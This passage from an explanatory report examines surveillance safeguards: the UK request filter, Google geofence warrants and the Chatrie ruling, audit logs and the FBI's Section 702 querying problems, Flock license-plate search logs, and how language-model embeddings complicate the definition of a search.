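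The independent check comes in step 2. For most police requests, the authorizing official works at the commissioner's office, IPCO. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office authorized more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, or about 1,200 every working day. Applications for communications data had risen by 31.5 percent since 2020, while the office's budget for 2025–26 was about 4 percent lower than the year before. IPCO reported generally good compliance but warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections.

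### A safeguard or a search engine

The government presented the filter as a privacy safeguard, but Open Rights Group's *Request Filter* calls it "a data analytics product, or even a search engine." *Super-spy search engine still being pursued in the shadows* (Fiveash, 2017) reported that critics considered it a distributed database, in which the data stays with the companies but the government can search all of it together. The Home Office disliked the word "database" but admitted that the system would speed up complex inquiries.

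DARPA had defended Total Information Awareness in the same way, by promising to leave data with whoever held it. The defense is stronger here because the filter accepts only the question that an official has approved and, unlike a database, keeps nothing for an analyst to browse afterwards. But the critics were right that the filter does more than limit intrusion. Its purposes under the code also include combining fragmented data and reducing the work of analysis, and both would make it easier for police to ask questions they now find too laborious.

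That could change how officials judge a request. A request for every phone near three train stations looks excessive if the police will receive all the numbers, but modest if they will receive only two. The code addresses this by instructing officials to consider whether the data going into the filter is proportionate, even if the police will never see most of it. It is hard to say whether an official with a long queue of applications would refuse a search on that ground alone.

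### Whether anyone has used it

In 2017 the Home Office said in response to a freedom of information request that "no work is currently underway to design a request filter," according to Fiveash. It had built early demonstrations for a parliamentary committee but had hired no suppliers and planned no pilot. The sections of the Act that permit the filter came into force in February 2019.

Official documents since then have said very little about the filter. The ministry's statutory report on how the Act was working (Home Office, 2023) reviewed seven topics, but not the filter. It gives results for trials of another new power in the Act, the use of records showing which internet services people connect to. Those trials identified more than 120 people visiting websites devoted to images of child abuse, and the authorities could confirm that they already knew of only four. The *Investigatory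 Powers Act 2016 (IPA 2016) Post Implementation Review* (Home Office, 2023) mentions the filter among the provisions whose costs to business the government reimburses. IPCO's report for 2024 does not name the filter in its list of eight key issues.

This evidence could be explained either by a filter that the Home Office never finished or by one that works without causing trouble. The 2025 code does not settle the matter, since a code can set rules for a system that does not yet exist. The Act requires a yearly report to the commissioner on how the filter is functioning, including how much data it destroyed. That report would presumably answer the question, but it does not go to the public. Although the filter is the most carefully regulated example of staged disclosure in this field, there seems to be no published count of the searches it has run.

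### Google's three steps

Much more is known about Google's procedure, because a defendant challenged it up to the U.S. Supreme Court. A geofence is a virtual boundary around a place, and a geofence warrant orders a company to hand over data on the phones inside the boundary at a particular time. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Apple, Uber and other companies have also received these warrants, but Google is the only one known to have responded.

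Google could answer because of a feature called Location History, which more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, using satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and other sources. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. It kept running when the phone was not in use, and after the user deleted the app through which they had first turned it on.

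On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and security footage showed that the robber had come from the direction of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing more. In June they got a warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. Google's answer came in three steps:

| Step | Phones | What the police received | Who chose the phones |
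|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | The warrant fixed the place and time |
| 2 | 9 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | The police, under pressure from Google |
| 3 | 3 | Names and other identifying information | The police |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. Chatrie later pleaded guilty.

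For the people nearby, this was much better than a tower dump. The police learned the names of three people but not those of 16 others. But the warrant meaningfully limited only the first step. For the other two steps, it said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. It apparently set no maximum number of phones, and no judge reviewed the officers' choices.

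The officers first asked for account information and unlimited further data on all 19 phones, according to *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case supporting neither side. They settled for nine phones at the second step only because Google insisted. The protection in the later steps therefore depended on Google's bargaining, and another company, or Google on a busier day, might not have bargained.

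Google's procedure kept the stages of selective revelation but left out the judge whom Tygar had put between them.

### What a masked trail gives away

The second step matters because a record of someone's movements can identify them even without a name attached. A position every two minutes for two hours makes about 60 positions, each accurate to about 20 meters, which is close to the width of a suburban house lot. If a phone spends the last half hour in one house, property records will suggest who lives there, and the police hardly need the third step. The first step revealed less because it covered only a circle of about 17 acres, so for most people it showed only that somebody had visited or passed through.

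Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four location points, each recorded only to the nearest hour and cell tower, were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users. To name the person behind a trail, an observer still has to know where that person was at those four moments. Police can often find that out from cameras or card payments, and can then pick out the matching trail, as in Sweeney's attack on hashed records. The Home Office warned in 2023 that most data about human activity might in theory lead to a real identity.

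The six people whom the police dropped between the second and third steps lost some privacy even if nobody identified them. Officers had two hours of their movements, including movements well away from the credit union, and only the officers' restraint kept them from identifying those people.

### The ruling in *Chatrie*

The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit then ruled that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

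On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the Location History data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Under an older rule, people lose their constitutional protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. In 2018 the Court had refused to apply that rule to a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. Kagan found Location History more revealing than the cell tower records because it logged a phone's location an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101.

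The government argued that two hours were too short to count, but Kagan replied that the amendment applies even before the police go too far. The Court also rejected the argument that users had chosen to turn the feature on. Google had prompted them repeatedly and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the three steps were lawful. A search can be reasonable if police have a valid warrant, which requires probable cause (good grounds to expect evidence of a crime) and a particular description of what they may search. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant met those requirements at each step.

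Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have decided that too. Jackson wrote that the later steps gave officers a "roving commission" to demand more data without a magistrate's approval. If the Fourth Circuit agrees, police could presumably fix the problem by returning to a judge before each step, a procedure close to what Tygar proposed.

The decision will probably not help Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), published two weeks after the ruling, predicted that the good-faith exception would keep the evidence admissible. Justice Samuel Alito likewise wrote in dissent that "not one iota of the majority opinion will affect the outcome." The exception also weakens staged disclosure in general, because officers who can use evidence obtained under a defective warrant lose little by asking for too much at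 the second step.

### Google ends its part

By the time of the ruling, Google could no longer carry out the procedure. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Alito thought this was a good reason for the Court not to have taken the case.

This protects bystanders better than any staged disclosure process, because Google has no central store to search. But if a robber left a trail only in Location History, police now have to identify the robber before they can search the phone. It is unclear how much this hampers investigations, since the Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

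The change covers one company's feature. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. After *Chatrie*, police who want such data will normally need a valid warrant, but nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can be valid. An app company that receives its first geofence warrant may have no three-step procedure and no lawyers who would insist on narrowing the request, for example from 19 phones to nine.

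### The dispute over filtered dragnets

Google had to search records on hundreds of millions of people to find 19 phones. Some critics object to that search, however few names it produces. Police need grounds to suspect that a house contains evidence before they search it. Here they had good grounds to think that somebody's records contained evidence, but they had no grounds to suspect almost everyone else whose records Google searched.

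In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi accepted this argument in a case about the robbery of a postal worker. It held that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has supported bills in New York and California to ban geofence warrants. Requiring a judge's approval between the steps would not satisfy these critics, because the search they object to happens during the first step.

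The law professor Jane Bambauer made the best-known opposing argument in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*. She would accept a dragnet that identifies to the police only people who are very likely to be guilty, if the police use it evenhandedly and make arrests only for serious misconduct. This position has much in its favor, because a computer that checks a bystander's location and discards it does the bystander no obvious harm. Without such data, officers may question people on much weaker grounds.

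The Midlothian search meets the condition about seriousness, since the crime was an armed robbery. Evenhandedness is harder to judge from one case, because it depends on which crimes lead police to ask for a geofence. But the search was barely filtered in Bambauer's sense. The police received data on 19 phones and identified three people, and prosecutors charged one of them with the robbery. Being within 150 meters of a credit union in a particular hour is weak evidence of involvement in a robbery there. The search for the High Country Bandits was much closer to the ideal, because very few phones are near several rural banks when each is robbed. A filter works well when the crime leaves a rare combination of traces, which a single robbery usually doesn't.

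Someone could therefore accept Bambauer's argument, reject most geofence warrants, and still approve a search of three crime scenes through something like the British filter. The two sides disagree more deeply about a search that would reveal only the guilty. Bambauer measures the intrusion mainly by what reaches the police. The critics are concerned about the power to search everyone at will, which exists even when the results are accurate and passes to the next government along with the data.

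*Chatrie* partly supports each side. Michael Price, who represented Chatrie, told CyberScoop that people now have a privacy right in their data "no matter how short the timeframe." The majority also wrote that "whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds," as WilmerHale notes, which makes it harder to argue that an accurate filter falls outside the Fourth Amendment. But the Court said the search occurred when the police acquired the data, and did not say that Google's own scan of its users was a search. Bambauer's argument also concerns whether a search is reasonable, and the justices left that question open.

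The next cases may involve warrants requiring a search company to identify people who looked up particular words. These can be far more precise than geofence warrants, since few people search for a stranger's address in the week before an arson there. But the company must also go through everyone else's searches, which many people consider more private than their location.

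## Audit logs and query rules, 2003 to 2026

The officers in the Midlothian case chose nine phones and then three, and no judge reviewed their choices. An audit log would have recorded what they asked for and why, so that somebody could check later, but it would not have stopped them. Logging is the simplest of the four designs and has the longest public record, mainly because logs have caused the FBI trouble over its searches of Section 702 material.

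### Logs that nobody can rewrite

After September 11 the Markle Foundation, a New York charity focused on information technology, convened a task force on national security. The task force's December 2003 report, *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security*, proposed that agencies keep their own data and find each other's data through shared directories, with access rules and an audit trail. The next year Dempsey, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Rosenzweig argued that the trail should be immutable, so that even the people running the system could not change it. Congress adopted part of the task force's idea in its 2004 intelligence reform law, which ordered a network for sharing terrorism information and listed audits, but not immutability, among the safeguards. In 2006 Jonas, the inventor of ANNA, and the law professor Peter Swire wrote a paper for the task force on how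 agencies could use immutable audit logs.

An administrator can delete a line from an ordinary log file. The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry's code is computed from both the entry and the previous code. In a toy version, each entry is a single number. The software adds the previous code to it, squares the sum, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code.

| Search | Entry | Code | Code if someone changes entry 2 to 41 |
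|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 35 | 31 | 81 |
| 3 | 20 | 79 | 16 |
| 4 | 58 | 48 | 44 |

For the second search, 47 plus 35 is 82, whose square is 6,724, and dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 31. Changing that entry normally changes every code after it, including the last, but with so few possible remainders, a forger could find a substitute that gives the same code, such as 65 in place of 35. A real hash has so many possible codes that nobody can find such a substitute in practice.

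A forger who controls the computer can more easily change the entry and recompute all the later codes. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody else holds a recent code. An agency could, for example, send each day's last code to a court. Since the 1990s, Surety, a company that sells digital time stamps, has printed its codes in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where they would be very hard to alter.

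An inspector who gets yesterday's code from the court and recomputes the chain can be confident that nobody has since altered, removed or reordered the entries that code covers. The inspector can't tell whether the log includes every search, because the chain is still intact if a search tool never writes an entry. The inspector also can't tell whether the stated reasons are true. If an officer types "drug investigation" while looking up an ex-girlfriend, the chain still passes the check.

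Engineers can reduce the risk of missing entries by designing the database to return results only after it has logged the query. The National Research Council's guard, meant to control all access to a database, could do this, but only if there was no other way in. Catching false reasons takes a person who compares them with the case files. In practice, missing entries and false reasons have mattered more than tampering.

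### The NSA's alert list

The first big test of audit logs and query rules was the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records. From May 2006 the agency received them in bulk under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Under the reasonable-suspicion rule, a designated official had to approve each number before analysts could search for it. The system had to log who ran each search, when, and what they asked for.

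In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had also been running an "alert list" of phone numbers, which software compared with each day's new call records. Officials had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers, but the NSA had reported to the court that officials had approved all of them. The agency explained that its staff had thought the approval rule covered only the archive that analysts searched, not incoming records. Judge Reggie Walton rejected this reading as illogical and wrote that the NSA had violated the safeguards so systematically that they had "never functioned effectively."

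The government also disclosed that 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers without approval. They had not realized they were searching those records.

Until September 2009, Walton made the NSA get the court's permission for each number. The agency also installed software that blocked any search starting from an unapproved number. This was a better safeguard than the log because it stopped improper searches before they ran. Justice Department lawyers had learned of the alert list at a briefing. They probably could not have found it by reading logs of analysts' searches, because the NSA did not treat the daily comparison as a search. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

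### How logs exposed the FBI's searches

Four agencies receive the unedited messages that Section 702 surveillance collects and may search them for an American's name, phone number or email address. The FBI has caused most of the controversy, although it receives only part of the collection. That part covered about 3 percent of the targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

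An FBI search must be for foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be designed to avoid bringing in unnecessary material. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how poorly the FBI followed these rules. Auditors from the Justice Department's National Security Division found few problems for several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. From about 2016 they found a growing number of violations, many from what they called "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Some came from "batch jobs," in which an agent runs a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

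The logs revealed these searches but not the reasons for them. Agents at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center had to write down why they expected a search for an American to produce foreign intelligence, but FBI agents did not. In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, partly because FBI agents did not have to record their reasons. The court thought that writing down a reason would help auditors and make agents consider whether a search met the standard.

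The FBI then changed its systems to make agents give a reason before reading the results, but it let them choose one from a menu, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation. In 2021 the court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to stating facts. That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with a box where agents had to write their own explanation.

Auditors kept finding improper searches, including searches for protesters, Capitol riot suspects and members of Congress, and batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's labels determine which searches get extra scrutiny, but these labels were unreliable. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, over 90 percent of which were searches for Americans that agents had not marked as such.

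Some of the searches were accidental. Agents often searched many databases at once, and until 2021 the system included Section 702 material unless they opted out, a default the FBI chose so that agents would not miss a threat. Like the NSA's 31 analysts, these agents searched sensitive records without knowing it, which logs could not prevent.

### The rules of 2021 to 2024

The FBI and Congress changed the rules in stages:

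| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 material unless the agent opts in |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches |
| Fall 2021 | Agents must write their own reason for searching for an American |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and a lawyer those for religious figures |
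| June 2023 | Repeated careless violations bring escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Agents must write the reason before searching, and a lawyer must approve every batch job |
| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days |

The last row comes from the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years. The Act also wrote most of the earlier changes into law and, with a few exceptions, banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Emergencies involving a threat to life are exempt from the approval rule.

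The opt-in rule seems to have had the largest immediate effect, but the drop in searches is a misleading measure of it. According to the oversight board's report, the FBI ran about 3.17 million searches for Americans in the first half of 2021 but only 223,041 in the second half, a fall of 93 percent. One user's batch jobs accounted for almost all of the first-half searches. That user was looking for American victims of a Russian cyberattack on infrastructure, a very different purpose from looking for campaign donors.

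Auditing every search became practical only because the number of searches fell so sharply. Auditors reviewed about 9,100 searches for Americans in the year after the Act, or 175 a week. At the 2020 volume, they would have had to review more than 16,000 a week. Before the Act, they reviewed only samples, and the Justice Department audited some small field offices only once every four years.

Justice Department lawyers and a team of seven FBI auditors both still check every search marked as involving an American. The Inspector General thought this duplication wasteful and recommended that the lawyers continue their full review even after the legal duty to do so expired in April 2026, while the FBI's auditors focused on other work. Congress had also asked for a study of software that could monitor searches in near real time. Intelligence officials concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the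 resources to introduce it within a year.

The FBI logs the searches its deputy director approves, and the Inspector General recommended that it also record the requests the deputy director turns down. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. But if nobody records refusals, an outsider can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. This matters more now that searches in the sensitive categories have risen from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational needs and greater familiarity with the rules, but had not studied it.

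The law also bars political appointees from approving these searches. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI told the Inspector General that he held a career position, so the bar did not apply. Bongino declined to be interviewed for the review.

### From 3.4 million to 7,413

The government has published a count of the FBI's searches for Americans for each year since 2020, with each year running from December to November.

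| Year | Different search terms used |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures are lower than some that the FBI gave earlier. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* cites up to 3.4 million searches in 2021 and around 200,000 the year after. The difference is in the counting. The old method counted every search, while the new one counts each term once a year. An agent who looked up the same email address on ten days used to add ten to the total and now adds one. (Someone with an email address and two phone numbers can still add three.)

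The familiar figures of 3.4 million and 57,094 are different measures. Counted by the same method, the number of terms fell by 98 percent, from 2.96 million to 57,094, so the change in method explains very little of the decline from 2021. It explains much more of the apparent drop from 200,000 in 2022, since the new method gives 119,383 for that year. Because 2021 was so unusual, 2020 is probably the best starting point, and the number of terms has fallen by 99 percent since then.

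The auditors counted a third way, including repeat searches, and found 9,100 from April 2024 to April 2025. The other three agencies reported 7,724 terms that they approved or used in 2025, so the FBI now accounts for slightly less than half of all reported terms.

FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA Section 702 rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter to senators described in Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that the number had "increased slightly." The increase was about a third, though from a very low base.

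FBI and Justice Department staff told the Inspector General that agents may now be searching too little and missing threats. They blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment, which some agents called "FISA jail." None of the agents who run searches said they were personally reluctant to search, and nobody has studied the reasons for the decline in searches. Agents may also decide the form is not worth filling out because many searches find nothing.

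The Justice Department told the oversight board that agents may be reading through Section 702 material by hand instead of searching it, though the department had only anecdotal evidence. If so, the decline in searches overstates the gain in privacy, because an agent who reads a whole file sees more about the people in it than one who searches for a single name. Reading by hand also leaves no entry in the log of searches.

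### The advanced filter

The FBI keeps most of its Section 702 material in a database that the Inspector General calls System 1. Witnesses described it as "antiquated" and "clunky." Since 2014, according to the oversight board's staff, it has had a tool called the participants filter, part of what the Justice Department called an "advanced filter function." An agent used it like this:

1. The agent ran an ordinary search, such as one for a foreign target's email address.
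2. In the results, the agent used a menu or search bar to select a case file or the target's account.
3. The filter listed the "participants," the people who had communicated with the target. The menu also showed how many times each one appeared.
4. The agent selected a participant and read that person's communications.

If the target was a shipping broker abroad and one participant was a dentist in Ohio, an agent who selected the dentist was searching for an American's messages. The system did not require the agent to state whether the dentist was American, why the agent wanted the messages or which lawyer had approved the search. It also kept no record of the search.

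The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's searches have no access to System 1. They discovered the filter in August 2024 by watching FBI staff work during a review at a field office. By then the new law had required reasons, approvals and audits for four months. The lawyers promptly notified the FISA Court and sent it an update in December, but they concluded only in February 2025 that using the filter counted as a query. They reasoned that it ran a new, narrower search and did not just sort the results of the old one. The FBI switched the filter off later that month. It then rebuilt the tool so that each use produces the normal prompts and leaves a record, and turned it back on later in 2025 after the lawyers approved the new version.

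No one can say how often agents used the filter to read Americans' messages, because the system did not record its use. The lawyers thought that most searches made with the filter would have met the standard if the original search did, but that any searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on reasons, approvals and record-keeping. They found no sign that agents had used the filter for searches in the sensitive categories or just to find evidence of a crime, but without records they could hardly rule it out.

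The hash chain's first limitation applied here. If the FBI had chained its search log and deposited the codes with the court every night, the chain would have passed every check throughout the ten years agents used the filter.

### What 98.6 percent measures

For the year after the 2024 law, the Inspector General reported that 98.6 percent of the searches for Americans had followed the rules. The auditors found 127 violations in 9,089 searches:

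| Violation | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Missing or inadequate limits on the search | 13 |
| Not enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Deputy director's approval missing in a search involving the media | 7 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |

Only the first three kinds, 68 searches in all, broke the basic standard for searching. This was a marked change from the mass searches of 2020 and 2021, and the Inspector General concluded that the "widespread noncompliant querying" had apparently stopped. A mistyped phone number exposes a stranger's messages, but the cause is carelessness and the harm is small.

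The Inspector General cautioned that the review covered only one year, accepted the Justice Department's judgment of each search, and could not show that the improvement would last. The review's figure also depends on agents' labels, because the department audits all the searches that agents mark as American but only samples the others. In field office reviews covering 10,667 searches marked as foreign, auditors found 64 (about 0.6%) that were actually searches for Americans, most of which lacked the required approval. Auditors would have missed any similar searches outside the sample.

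The filter is a bigger problem because its searches are missing from both the 127 and the 9,089. If agents had used it on Americans 5,000 times that year without a written reason or approval, about 64 percent of searches would have followed the rules. The 5,000 is hypothetical, and nobody can supply the real number. The Inspector General described the episode separately, as an issue with the FBI's technology, and did not adjust the compliance rate.

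The oversight board's staff thought the privacy risks were "likely to have been minimal." Except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the agent's first search had already returned, all of which the agent was free to read. The staff also counted the episode as evidence that oversight worked, since somebody noticed the problem and told the court. The board lacked a quorum, so it never voted on the staff's report.

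The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the episode a systemic violation. The center, a legal institute at New York University that wants a warrant requirement for these searches, said that the true number of searches in 2024 was unknown and that nobody could take the compliance rate at face value. Just Security added that the figures for 2025 were incomplete too, because the counting year began in December 2024, while the filter was still running.

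The staff's argument about the smaller set of messages is weaker than it looks, because every search of Section 702 material returns a subset of what the FBI lawfully holds. The rules on searching exist because picking out one American from that material is an intrusion in itself, even if an agent could in theory have read everything. The argument is stronger if the first search returned few messages. With 40 results, the agent would probably have read the dentist's messages anyway, but with 40,000, the filter made it possible to find them.

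The critics are right that the published totals and the compliance rate are incomplete. But nothing public suggests that agents used the filter for searches like those for donors and protesters. The filter started from a foreign target's contacts, so it was poorly suited to looking up an American who had no contact with one.

### The secret opinion and the lapsed law

On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved the Section 702 program for another year in an opinion that is still classified. The American Prospect (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the judge "also objected to tools" that agencies with raw data had created to help analysts process messages. The Brennan Center, citing the *Times* and the *Washington Post*, says the FBI had been using another, similar filter without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly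 had similar tools.

If these reports are right, repairing the participants filter fixed one tool but did not settle what counts as a query, which seems to be the main dispute. An agency can sincerely believe it is sorting results while the court thinks it is searching them, much as the NSA thought its alert list fell outside the rule on archived records. A similar dispute has begun over software that uses AI to process stored messages.

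The public can't judge the court's objections because the government has refused to release the opinion. On April 30, Senator Wyden, who had also led the fight against Total Information Awareness, dropped his resistance to a short extension of Section 702 in exchange for help getting the opinion declassified (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the administration asking for its release, and according to The Washington Times (2026), Wyden expected a public version within 15 days. In a June 3 letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) said the administration had refused. He wrote that the opinion revealed "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights, and directed senators to a classified summary in a secure room.

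According to ODNI, the court's March 2025 opinion on the participants filter became public after about six months. By early December 2026, the newer opinion was almost nine months old. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding it, and EPIC has sued ODNI to get it.

Congress meanwhile failed to agree on a longer renewal, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that the law allows collection to continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, and that companies still have to hand over messages. The approval lasts until March 17, 2027. EPIC calls the court's order, which the public is not allowed to read, the only legal document keeping the program alive.

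As of late November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Wyden opposed renewing it without major reforms. Many reformers want agents to get a warrant or a similar court order before reading Americans' messages, a proposal that failed by one vote in the House in 2024.

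The drop in FBI searches has changed the argument over warrants. When the bureau was running more than 200,000 searches a year, the government said a warrant requirement would overwhelm the courts. Just Security points out that a few thousand would be far more manageable, and that most proposals would require a warrant only if a search showed that the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's figures, that condition would remove between 62 and 98 percent of the cases. Just Security also argues that a judge's decision would relieve agents of the fear of discipline, since a weak application would at worst be denied.

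This answers the workload objection well, and a judge is a stronger check than a supervisor in the same office. But a warrant rule would also apply only to what counts as a query. An agent who used the old participants filter never saw the screen requiring a lawyer's approval, and would not have seen one requiring a judge's. Congress would need to define "query" by what a tool does, for instance by including any function that picks out one person's communications, whatever the agency calls it.

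### License plate logs that outsiders can read

Outsiders know about the FBI's searches only through officials' summaries, court opinions and leaks, but in many states they can request police departments' logs of license plate searches under public records laws. Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells police departments cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates. Departments can let others search their cameras, so an officer in one state can look for a car in thousands of places at once. The officer enters a reason for each search, and a department can download a log of the searches that included its cameras.

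In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on a log of Flock license plate searches released by police in Danville, Illinois. The log included more than 4,000 searches by local and state police around the country that appeared to involve immigration or help for federal agencies. Officers had entered reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration." ICE had no contract with Flock, so its own records would not have shown this access. Illinois restricts the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement.

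Later that month 404 Media reported that a sheriff's deputy in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman and had entered as the reason that she "had an abortion." The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Records that emerged in October showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation then pooled logs from many departments, covering about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. A single police department probably would not have noticed this, since each sees only the log for its own cameras and has little reason to study what officers elsewhere are doing.

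Released logs can also expose an individual officer's searches. In 2026, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer with misconduct for looking up the cars of a romantic partner and the partner's ex almost 180 times. The searches came to light after one of the two checked a website that collects released Flock logs. The stated reason for the searches was "investigation," which an auditor sampling the reasons could easily have accepted but the victim immediately knew was false.

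The main advantage of letting outsiders read a log is that they have different information and suspicions from the people who run the system. The usefulness of their access depends on officers entering honest reasons, and the officers who typed "ICE" probably didn't expect strangers to read it. Now that they know, some may write less. Flock has added a menu of offense types, which makes the entries easier to count but brings back the weakness that the FISA Court saw in the FBI's menu in 2021.

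Released logs can also do harm. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that police departments had failed to redact logs properly, exposing the license plates of millions of searched vehicles. These vehicles belong to suspects, who may learn that the police are looking for them, and to victims, witnesses and people the police had no good reason to look up. The FBI could not publish its search terms, just as it would hesitate to give an airline its watch list, because doing so would reveal whom it is interested in.

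Besides a yearly total, the FBI could still publish the written reasons with the names removed, or let outside lawyers with security clearances read a random sample of the full entries. Either step would have helped with the searches of 2020, which had entries with poor reasons, but would not have uncovered the participants filter, which left no entries. Somebody from outside the bureau had to sit beside an agent and watch the screen to find it.

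## What language models change, 2023 to 2026

The older designs depend on four assumptions: a search is a term that somebody types, a record stays anonymous once the name is removed, analysts have time to look at only a few people, and sensitive data is kept behind access controls, with rules for anyone who gets access. Language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, have weakened all four, though some much more than others.

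### Searching by meaning

Congress defined a query of Section 702 material as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" Americans' communications. According to CERL, a center for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, the usual understanding behind such rules is that nobody knows what a stored message contains, or who took part in it, until a query retrieves it.

A keyword search system keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists each word and the messages containing it. Because smugglers seldom use the word "smuggling", an analyst who searches for it will miss most of their messages.

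Newer search engines also keep a semantic index, which *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes. When a document arrives, a language model turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Documents with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When somebody asks a question, the system turns that into an embedding too and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to it.

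Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without neat labels, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Text | Travel | Goods | Food | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "courier smuggling" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| "My cousin flies Thursday with the box" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "The spices came, so I'm making soup" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| "That soup was wonderful" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

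To get a score, the system multiplies each of a message's numbers by the question's number in the same column and adds the results. For the cousin, 0.8 times 0.6 plus 0.6 times 0.8 is 0.96. That message comes first although it shares no word with the question. (A cousin carrying a birthday present would score just as high.)

Embedding search requires a model to process every message before anyone runs a query. A keyword system also indexes every message in advance, but it records the words people wrote, whereas an embedding records the model's interpretation of them. An analyst could use the same embeddings to find smugglers or to find people who are in debt, grieving or angry at the government, whatever words they used.

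### What the FISA Court approved

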